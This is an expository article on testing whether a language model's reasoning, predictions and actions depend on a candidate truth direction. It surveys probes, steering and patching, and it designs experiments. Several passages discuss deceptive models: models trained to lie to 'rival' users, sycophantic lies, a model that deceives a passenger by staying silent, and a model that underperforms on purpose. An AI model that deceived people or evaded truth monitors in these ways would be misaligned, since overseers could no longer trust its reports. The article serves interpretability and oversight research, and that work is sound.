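# Testing whether a model's reasoning, predictions and actions depend on a candidate truth direction

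## Truth directions and the test by the final answer

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal states that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers look for such directions because a model's output is a poor guide to the information the model holds. A model trained to imitate human text can repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human approval can learn to produce errors that its raters fail to catch. If an internal quantity tracked truth regardless of the output, a monitor could read it instead. But one model contains several such directions, and finding one does not establish what it represents. A *candidate truth direction* is one whose meaning has not yet been established.

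### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its activations. Each layer in turn reads the activations and adds something to them, and the model converts the final result into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so studies of truth usually take them at the end of a statement, often at the full stop.

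One can picture the activations as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and a direction as an arrow in that space. How far the point lies along the arrow is a single number: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations, and a linear probe uses only this one number:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

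Here $h$ is the activation list minus its average over the training statements, $w$ is the direction, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression adjusts $w$ until the outputs match human labels. The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. It is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, two true statements sit at (3, 1) and (1, 2), and two false ones at (−1, −2) and (−3, −1). The averages are (2, 1.5) and (−2, −1.5), so their difference $\theta$ is (4, 3). The dot products with $\theta$ are 15 and 10 for the true statements and −10 and −15 for the false ones, which sorts all four correctly. But a probe that used only the first coordinate, or only the second, would also sort them correctly.

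Both methods need labels, and people can only label what people know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It subtracts from each version the average for its kind, so that the mere presence of "Yes" or "No" drops out, and then looks for a probe whose two outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. The probe minimises

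$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises outputs that do not add up to 1. The second penalises the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly with calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of direct answers from one of the models, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). But the objective does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so for the evaluation they used whichever labelling scored better on the test set.

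### Why more than one candidate survives

Consistency under negation is a weak filter. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the best possible loss. Let $h$ be any such feature, with value 0 or 1, and let the probe output $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1 - h$ for the "No" version. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

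The theorem shows that such probes exist, which is less than showing that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments as well. They took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative and appended a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, unsupervised methods then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. A more telling variant introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and missed the sentiment of the review. (A model tuned to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt laid Alice's view on more thickly.)

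Alice is a simple example of a serious confound. A *human-simulation feature* carries the model's estimate of what a human would say or believe about a claim. A *world-model feature* carries the model's own estimate of how things are, which it uses to get things right. The two agree on claims that people judge correctly. In the two-dimensional example, let the first number be the world-model feature and the second the human-simulation feature. All four training statements are easy, so the two features agree on them and the difference of means is a blend of both. Suppose we add a popular misconception at (−2, 3). The world-model feature is negative, which means "false", and the human-simulation feature is positive, which means "true". The blend gives 4 × (−2) + 3 × 3 = 1, a narrow "true". Such a statement is a *disagreement item*, a test case on which two candidate truth directions give opposite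 readings. Even a large dataset needs such items to distinguish the candidates.

Collin Burns, first author of the contrast-consistent search paper, argued in 2022 that there would be few candidates. He had in mind a future language model that knows more than any human. Such a model would still represent what a human would say, because it needs to do so to predict human text. He thought that it would also come to represent whether a claim is actually true, or that a modest change to its prompt or training would bring this about, because a good predictor shown a run of correct answers to questions that no human can answer should expect the next answer to be correct too. But a model gains little from computing, for every sentence it reads, whether Bill Gates would agree with it. Burns therefore expected only a handful of truth-like features, and he thought that a search like his could list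 them, for instance by finding one and then looking for another that does not correlate with it. He guessed that choosing among them would take 1 to 3 more bits, meaning two to eight candidates, and he regarded even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, as manageable.

These are conjectures, and Burns presented them as such. He also suspected that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say and nothing beyond it. To settle the last bit, he proposed asking questions that only the model can answer. On these, the human-simulation feature should hover around 50/50 and the model's own estimate should be firm. This works where people who don't know the answer are unsure. Where people confidently hold a misconception, both features give firm readings, so firmness can't tell them apart. Farquhar and colleagues were more pessimistic. They expected that even more refined unsupervised methods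 would have difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Work on why truth directions arise also leaves this question open. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements occur alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. With longer training, it learned to separate true from false statements along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text improved its predictions of what came next. This is a good reason for some truth-like direction to exist, but an equally good reason for a model of human text to track what the writer believes, since that also helps predict the next sentence.

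### Moving the direction and asking for a verdict

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The standard remedy is to change the activations along the direction while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave this test its usual form in *The Geometry of Truth*, using LLaMA-2 models and short, uncontroversial statements.

They first found where to intervene. Their prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:", and they replaced the activations at one token and one layer at a time with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. The model's answer shifted towards "TRUE" for three groups of positions: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as representing whether the whole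 statement was true. Then they fitted directions on one topic, such as cities and countries, and tested them on another, the meanings of Spanish words. The prompt showed two labelled examples and then a new statement to label. They scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

Their measure is the *normalised indirect effect*. Let $PD$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements: $PD^+$ for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ for false ones after adding the direction. Then

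$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

A value of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. If false statements start at −0.8, true ones start at 0.7, and the intervention raises the false ones to 0.4, the effect is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. The opposite experiment subtracts the direction from true statements and swaps the roles of the two classes. The results for four directions, tested on the Spanish words, were as follows.

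| Direction, and the text it came from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, cities with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, cities with negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search, cities with negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

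The directions in the first three rows separated true from false Spanish statements about equally well, yet in the 13-billion-parameter model they moved the verdict by very different amounts. How accurately a direction classifies truth is therefore a poor guide to its causal influence. The direction in the last row came from text with no factual content that ended in either the model's most likely next word or its hundredth most likely. It classified truth poorly but still moved verdicts most of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability were so strongly correlated (0.95) for the Spanish statements. A direction can thus score well on the test without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that uncontroversial statements cannot separate what is true from what is commonly believed.

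Later work suggests that a truth direction can depend on the layer, the kind of statement and the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked the negated sentences almost exactly backwards. One direction worked for both only in the middle layers. True and false sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", became separable in still later layers. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement gave a direction nearly at right angles to the one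 from the bare statement. In any test that ends in a verdict, asking for the verdict may therefore change which direction separates true statements from false ones.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general and narrow truth directions in the same model. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics also worked on the other domains in that list, but they were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model drops its original answer to match the user's stated belief. A probe trained on all of these together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists. But on 1,024 factual questions put to an 8-billion-parameter model, steering along the general direction shrank the log-probability gap between right and wrong answers by 0.07, while steering along the narrow directions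 widened it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are small, and Ying and colleagues attribute the difference partly to testing only factual questions.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reused this measure with "YES" and "NO" for deception, sycophancy and the recognition of high-stakes situations. It also had another language model grade the text that the steered model wrote. For high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, the strongest steering gave a normalised indirect effect of 1.34, more than the full gap between the classes. The behaviour grade rose from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. The grades are rough, because there were only 24 generations per setting and nobody had checked the grader against human raters, but steering barely changed the model's behaviour despite its large effect on the "YES" or "NO"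 answer.

### Consumers of a feature

A *consumer* of a feature is any later computation whose result depends on that feature. For the claim that the 9:15 train is not running today, one possible consumer is the model's *report*, its answer when asked whether the claim is true. Others are a reasoning step that concludes a passenger relying on that train will miss a noon meeting, and a prediction that the departure board will show "Cancelled". An action can also be a consumer, such as buying a seat on the 8:45 instead when the model is working as a travel-booking agent.

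The final-answer test examines only the model's report, so a high score shows that a direction is a *report-driving feature*, one that determines the model's answer about a claim, regardless of what its other computations rely on. A human-simulation feature, which represents what a person would say about the claim, could also get a perfect score, since a model trained to imitate people or win their approval may well base its answers on that estimate. The wider test measures whether the model's inferences, predictions and actions depend on the same direction, and whether they get worse when an experimenter changes it to represent the wrong truth value. The rationale is that a model's own view is the one it uses to get things right.

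## Why use in correct work might identify the model's own view

A model that regularly gets passengers to their meetings must have some source of information about trains. The case for the wider test starts from this thought and has four steps:

1. A model that succeeds reliably at tasks with checkable results has an estimate of how things are, at least on the points that decide those results.
2. The computations that bring the success draw on this estimate.
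3. If a feature serves only the model's reports, an experimenter can set it to the wrong truth value without harming any other work.
4. So if setting a feature to the wrong truth value damages work that the model was doing correctly, the feature carries the model's own estimate.

The opening claim holds only for tasks without shortcuts. A model that always books the earliest train of the day would reach every meeting without estimating whether the 9:15 is running. The conclusion also goes further than the steps before it, which show only that a feature serves something besides reports if falsifying it does damage. The damage could come from the size of the intervention, since a large enough push along almost any direction will spoil a model's output. Or the feature could be a human-simulation feature, which the model relies on because people are right about most things. Ruling out these possibilities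 requires showing that the model does what would make sense if the claim had the opposite truth value, and that it does so on items where its own estimate differs from the human one.

### Beliefs as guides to action and inference

The idea of identifying a belief by what it does long predates language models. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer" (reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers*, 1990). He judged the strength of a belief by what a person would do because of it, not by how strongly she feels it. Suppose a passenger can buy a £6 seat on a backup coach in case her planned journey is cancelled, and missing her meeting would cost £40. If she buys the seat, she acts as if the chance of a cancellation were above 6/40, or 15%, whatever she says about it. But a passenger who cared less about the meeting might hold the same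 belief and not buy the seat, so we can infer a person's beliefs from her actions only if we also know what she wants.

Economists get round this by paying people for accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the usual scheme. Someone announces a probability $x$ for an event and receives $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if it happens and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. If she believes the event has probability $p$, her expected payment changes with $x$ at the rate $2(p - x)$, so she earns most by announcing exactly $p$. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. They also thought that a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because it consisted only of text. Models that operate software as agents now give us more behaviour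 to study, but we still have to guess at the goals behind it.

Ramsey's account concerns action. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, added inference. He wanted to distinguish beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He argued that beliefs have two distinguishing features: people can normally become aware of them and report them, and they are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to any other, given suitable further beliefs. His main example is grammar. Speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules. Suppose that their minds store some rule *r*, and that one speaker comes to believe that if *r* holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She is likely to conclude that he is mistaken if she believes *r*, but she will not if she merely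 has *r* stored, even if the stored rule helps her to understand every sentence she hears.

Stich's speaker has a state that does useful work but that she can't report. Truth directions raise the opposite worry, that the model may use a feature in its reports but not in its reasoning. A later essay on the Philosophy of Brains website, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes the human equivalent. A person is disposed to judge that a grammatical principle holds, and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. It is hard to say whether such a person believes the principle. If a feature drives only a model's reports, it is similarly hard to say whether the feature represents what the model believes.

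A feature can still be in that position if one inference depends on it. Gilbert Harman thought that we infer what we see from the stimulation of our retinas, and he concluded that retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich agreed that we may well make such inferences, but he rejected the conclusion because retinal stimulations lead to only a narrow range of beliefs. By this standard, a candidate truth direction has to affect a model's conclusions on many unrelated subjects. In the Chomsky example, the speaker has only just learned the connection between the rule and the conclusion, which suggests testing models with new connections too. An experimenter could tell a model that if the 9:15 train is not running, the blue envelope contains the key, and then ask where the key is. The model can't have learned that association in training, so it has to use the claim about the train.

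Intellectualists about belief give more weight to what people say than to what they do, because they think the states behind people's words respond better to evidence or are better connected by inference. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that the states behind words and the states behind actions both meet these criteria imperfectly and are equally good candidates for belief. This is also a problem for the argument from use, because it removes any general reason to prefer the states behind actions. But a monitor only needs to track the estimate that will decide what the model does, and for that purpose it matters little which state counts as belief.

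### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the stock example of smoke, which carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it. A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a property in this sense. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding treats this as only the first of three criteria for saying that a model represents a property of its input. The model must also use the information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

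She turns each criterion into a measurement. She measures information by how much the activations reduce our uncertainty about the property. If half of a set of statements are true, we start with one bit of uncertainty about each. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations, so a loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth.

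To test for use, the experimenter changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse "in an expected way". In Harding's example, a model continues "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the intervention. If it gives each 50% afterwards, the intervention has removed information about whether the subject is singular. If it switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may have dropped just as far, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the drop is no evidence about that property. If the output also gets worse on inputs for which the property is irrelevant, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

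The same reasoning applies to truth. Suppose the 9:15 is cancelled and an experimenter changes the model's estimate from "cancelled" to "running". A model that uses the estimate should then book the 9:15. If it books an unrelated hotel or produces gibberish, we learn nothing about what the feature represents.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter looks at the model's failures. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, correcting the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. To test for truth in the same way, the experimenter would find a booking that went wrong because the model took a cancelled train to be running, correct the estimate and see whether the booking improves. An improvement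 is arguably better evidence than damage, because far fewer disturbances can repair a booking than ruin one.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria for representation. It argues that representing something correctly or incorrectly does not by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails. One can accept this as a point about definitions and still run the experiment, because a repaired booking is evidence about what the feature does.

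### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Harding had linguistic properties in mind, such as whether a noun is plural. Herrmann and Levinstein address truth directly and propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be right on questions where we expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one begins by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Accuracy alone is weak evidence. They trained probes by a method that another team had used on statements without negations. When they added negations, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method.

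*Coherence* requires that a statement and its negation get opposite readings, that a paraphrase get the same reading as the original, and that the method still work when two statements are joined by "and". But the property "most Westerners believe this" also meets these requirements, or nearly does.

*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the activations work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. It makes the representation useful to whoever is reading it, but a model could in principle track the truth well in a different way for each subject.

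*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when it works out what to write. A model that moves from false beliefs to true ones should generally get better at its tasks, whatever they are.

A good human-simulation feature could satisfy the first three criteria. It would be accurate on settled questions, because people are right about them. It would be about as coherent as the opinions it tracks, and a model could compute it the same way for every subject. Only use could distinguish it from the model's own estimate.

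Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with two imaginary cases. In one, the model reads that someone is leaving the house in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some temporary protection, this is evidence of use. In the other case, one record player costs $50 and a similar one costs $75, and the experimenter pushes "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. A model that uses the representation should now recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. In both cases the reasoning remains sensible and only the factual premise has changed, which is the kind of damage Harding means by "an expected way".

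These examples are illustrations, and running them as experiments would raise two difficulties. First, the sentence about umbrellas is not in the prompt, so the experimenter would have to add it or find where the model represents that fact while reading about the rain. Second, everybody knows that umbrellas keep people dry, so the model's own estimate agrees with its estimate of human opinion. If the model switched to the newspaper, we would learn that it uses one of these estimates, but not which one.

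Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that comprehensive tests of use across domains and tasks do not yet exist. They say this is because we do not know the overall procedure that a model follows. In grammar, we know that changing "people" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" instead of "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on everything else the model is trying to do. They cite Marks and Tegmark's experiment as an existing attempt, but it examines only the model's report.

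### What flipping each estimate should do

Let *W* be the model's estimate of whether a claim is true, and *H* its estimate of whether a human would say it is true. Both depend on the text and on what the model learned in training. In a causal diagram of the hypothesis under test, arrows run from *W* to a reasoning step, a prediction and an action, and from *H* to the model's report. Whether an arrow also runs from *W* to the report is an open question, and the answer may differ between models.

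Suppose the operator cancelled the 9:15 train overnight, but passengers still go by the printed timetable. For the claim "The 9:15 is not running today", *W* reads "true" and *H* reads "false", because a passenger would say that the train is running. Suppose also that the model learned from human approval to report what people expect to hear. The table shows the model's behaviour when an experimenter changes nothing, flips *W*, or flips *H*.

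| | No change | *W* flipped | *H* flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the claim | "False" | "False" | "True" |
| Reasoning: does a passenger relying on the 9:15 make a noon meeting? | No | Yes | No |
| Prediction: the live departure board | "Cancelled" | "On time" | "Cancelled" |
| Action: the seat it buys | 8:45 | 9:15 | 8:45 |

Flipping *W* makes the three pieces of correct work wrong but leaves the incorrect report unchanged, while flipping *H* corrects the report and changes nothing else. An experimenter who looked only at the report would conclude that *H* is the important direction. If the model based its report on *W* instead, flipping *W* would change all four rows and flipping *H* would change none.

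Two more arrows complicate this picture. A model may well work out what people believe by starting from what is true and adjusting for known errors, which would add an arrow from *W* to *H*. Flipping *W* before the model has computed *H* could then change the report too, but flipping *H* would still leave *W* unchanged, so the asymmetry remains. The other arrow runs from the report to everything the model writes afterwards. Once the model has written that the claim is false, it can reason from that verdict, so a feature that drives only reports could still damage later work. The experimenter can remove this arrow by not asking for a verdict before the work.

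A little algebra shows why the choice of items matters so much. Let an action depend on some estimate that is right on a fraction $a$ of the items. The action succeeds with probability $u$ when the estimate is right and $v$ when it is wrong. Its success rate is $au + (1-a)v$ before the intervention and $(1-a)u + av$ after the experimenter flips the estimate on every item, so flipping lowers it by

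$$(2a - 1)(u - v)$$

With $a = 0.9$, $u = 0.95$ and $v = 0.15$, success falls from 87% to 23%. If the estimate is right only half the time, average success does not change, even though the action depends completely on the estimate. It therefore makes sense to test on items where the model initially succeeds, as Harding recommends for her criterion of use.

The argument from use can identify *W* through disagreement items, which people get wrong and the model gets right. On these items, $a = 1$ for *W*, so flipping *W* lowers the success rate of an action that depends on it from 95% to 15%. For *H*, $a = 0$, so flipping *H* raises the success rate of an action that depends on it from 15% to 95%. On items that people get right, *W* and *H* agree, and flipping either one does the same harm to whatever depends on it. Damage on those items therefore shows only that the model relies on something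 that is usually right.

### When people judge the result

In many tasks, success depends on what people think. A pupil whose examiner marks from an outdated answer key does better by giving the outdated answer. A model predicting the next sentence of a newspaper article does better if it knows what the journalist believed. Flipping *H* would damage correct work in both cases, so an experimenter who followed the four steps mechanically would mistake *H* for the model's own view.

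The best reply is to choose results that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the claim, such as whether a program runs or a train turns up. It doesn't matter that the model also uses *H* elsewhere. Some tasks, such as deception, need both estimates. To make a passenger miss her meeting by saying nothing, a model needs to represent both that the train is not running and that she thinks it is. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a deceptive model will do better with true beliefs, just as a truthful one will, even though the two behave quite differently. Falsifying *W* would therefore spoil the deception, a case in which the model's words are an especially poor guide to its own view.

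This reply doesn't cover a model that has learned to rely on *H* everywhere, including when it books trains. If Burns was right, the models of 2022 were like this. Such a model would book the cancelled train, as everybody else would. It would then fail the disagreement items before anyone intervened on its activations, so there would be no correct work to damage. The test would be inconclusive, which is better than giving the wrong answer.

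### Knowledge that isn't about sentences

The second step of the argument, that successful work draws on the model's estimate, leaves open what form the estimate takes. Burns worried that a model might know a great deal but never compute whether a given sentence is true. He compared this to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has superhuman concepts of the games it plays but doesn't connect them to language. A language model's knowledge of trains could similarly be stored in features for departure times and platforms. A direction could then separate true sentences from false ones perfectly, even if the model used it only to report whether a sentence is true.

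To recommend the cheaper record player, a model only has to compare 50 with 75. It can do this without considering the sentence "75 is bigger than 50" at all, let alone whether it is true. An experimenter could then shift the model's representation of that sentence as far towards "false" as she liked, and the model would still recommend the $50 player. This wouldn't show that the model doesn't know which number is bigger.

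A failure to find damage is therefore ambiguous. The direction may represent someone else's view, or the model may keep its own view in another form. Either way, a monitor that reads the direction would not be tracking the information that guides the model's actions. To find out why, an experimenter can edit the text so that the train is running and see whether the booking changes. If it does, while flipping the direction has no effect, the information is affecting the booking through something other than the direction. She can also choose tasks that force the model to evaluate a sentence. For example, if the model gets two contradictory messages about the 9:15, one from the operator and one from a prankster, it can't simply copy a fact into its plan and has to settle which message to accept.

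Burns himself thought the worry would probably not come true. In 2022 he estimated a 75 to 80% chance, roughly, that future models would represent the truth of a sentence in the relevant sense, or that developers could easily get them to. Most of that probability came from the second possibility, which would involve suitable prompting or changes to training. If he is right, whether a model uses a truth direction for anything besides reporting may depend on how it is prompted or trained, and a result from one kind of prompt might not hold for another.

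### Whose standard of success?

Testing whether a model uses a direction to get things right requires a definition of "getting things right". Harding defines a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are, so a model represents a property only relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes the account less general and so less explanatory. If a feature represents truth when the model books trains, but we can't say whether it does when the model writes code, we have not learned much about the feature. The natural remedy, which comes from Stich, is to use many tasks with different standards of success and see whether the same direction matters in all of them.

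The experimenter's standard of success may also differ from the model's. For example, a model that is failing on purpose might book a cancelled train because it knows the train is cancelled. Flipping *W* would make it book the train that runs, so measured success would go up, just as it does for a model that naively relies on a mistaken *H*. Restricting the test to work the model already does correctly avoids this confusion, but it also leaves out some of the cases where knowing the model's view would be most useful.

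Within that restriction, the wider test replaces labels on statements with outcomes that someone can check. This helps when the outcome is easier to establish than the truth of the claim behind it. Herrmann and Levinstein list claims that can't go into a test set because there is no agreed answer, among them that most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins. Nobody can label that claim with confidence today, but we can check a model's predictions about particular vitamin trials when the results come in. Similarly, a reviewer may be unable to judge a claim about why a program crashes, but anyone can run the repaired program. If a direction matters for these successes, we have evidence about it on questions where human labels would at best have recorded human opinion.

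Testing by use has no advantage when the outcome is itself a human rating, because the test still relies on human labels, applied to results instead of statements. It also doesn't help when nothing observable depends on the claim. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, but no plan succeeds or fails because of it, so a test by use can't show which answer the model believes.

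## Setting up the test: separating the candidates and moving one at a time

To test which of two candidate truth directions a model relies on, an experimenter needs items on which their readings differ and a way to change one reading without changing the other. She also needs a score that separates the effect of a false estimate from the damage that any intervention does.

### Items on which the candidates disagree

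*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed what can go wrong without such items. In its experiment, the prompt contains a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using a one-letter code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for following these rules until it lied to every rival, then fitted a truth probe on the ally trials and scored it on the rival trials.

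The measure was again AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every pair of trials backwards scores 0. At the model's last layer, the probe averaged 0.006 over three training runs. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so fitting a truth probe and fitting a prescribed-answer probe use identical labels and produce the same probe. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so the probe's scores against the two labels must add up to 1. Its score of 0.006 against the truth is therefore a score of 0.994 against the prescribed answer. The low score could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. More ally trials would not have separated the two interpretations, because every ally trial fits both.

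The score of 1.000 shows that a linear probe could still recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had more training examples (700 rather than 350). The second probe cannot simply be relying on the prescribed answer and the user's role, however. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of those two features can reproduce that rule.

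A bigger concern is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a leftover copy of the text. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit. For example, one queue holds 74 items, another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial could decode a stated bit by layer 4, but it could not decode an inferred bit at all up to layer 16, after which it decoded the bit perfectly. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model learned to deceive reliably in this version, so the main result remains untested for facts that a model has to infer.

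Refitting the probe for each prompt wording can also make it look as if the wording determines whether the model keeps track of the truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to lie to rivals. Probes fitted separately on each wording's ally trials scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

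The wider test compares a model's reasoning, predictions and actions. The experimenter should fit each candidate direction once and freeze it, because if she fits a new one for each of the three, a difference between them may only reflect a difference between directions. However, a frozen direction can score poorly on facts unlike those it was fitted on. In one model, a direction that Jayabahu fitted on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on inferred bits, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. It therefore makes sense to fit on a mixture of stated and inferred facts, and to report the refitted score alongside the frozen one.

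We can apply these lessons to the train example, in which the candidates are the model's own estimate (*W*) and its estimate of what people would say (*H*). The experimenter invents the facts, so she can vary what the operator did independently of what passengers have heard:

| | Passengers expect the train to run | Passengers expect it to be cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| The train runs | *W* and *H* agree | *W* and *H* disagree |
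| The train is cancelled | *W* and *H* disagree | *W* and *H* agree |

With equal numbers in the four cells, knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. The researcher fits one probe to the first label and another to the second, both on all four cells. She takes the test's disagreement items from the cells marked "disagree", provided the model handles those items correctly.

The form of the answer also needs to vary. If she always asks whether the train is running, "true" and "yes" coincide, and a direction for saying "yes" will look like a truth direction. She can ask half the time whether the train is cancelled and assign the answer letters at random, as Jayabahu did. This matters because a model can represent the letter separately from the truth. In one Mistral-7B run, one probe read the prescribed letter with a score of 0.975 and another read the true bit perfectly.

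The experimenter should also report results separately for true and false claims. One of Jayabahu's Llama models gave rivals the same answer every time, and that answer was false whenever the bit was 1, which was about half the time. The model therefore seemed to lie to rivals on 46.5% of trials, which could be mistaken for half-learned deception.

An experimenter who invents the facts has labels for the cases that separate the candidates. But a direction for facts the model has just read may differ from one for facts it learned in training, so she still has to test the frozen direction on real misconceptions.

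### Formulas for changing one component

Let $h$ be the activations at one token and one layer, and let $v$ be a candidate direction scaled to length 1. The candidate's reading is the dot product $v \cdot h$. There are three common ways to change it:

$$\text{Steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{Ablation:}\quad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

$$\text{Swapping:}\quad h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{other}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

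Steering adds the dose $\alpha$ to the reading $v \cdot h$, and ablation sets the reading to zero. Swapping, a form of patching, sets it to its value in another run and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied which instruction a model follows when its system prompt and its user disagree. It used the formula $h + (T - v \cdot h)\,v$ to set the reading to a target $T$. Ablation is the case $T = 0$, and swapping takes $T$ from the other run.

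Suppose the claim that the 9:15 train is not running has a reading of 9, and that the reading is 5 when the prompt is edited so that the train is running. Swapping sets the reading to 5, and so does steering with $\alpha = -4$. Ablation sets it to 0, far below the reading of an ordinary false claim. To remove the information while keeping the reading in its normal range, the experimenter should set it to the average over true and false claims, which might be 7.

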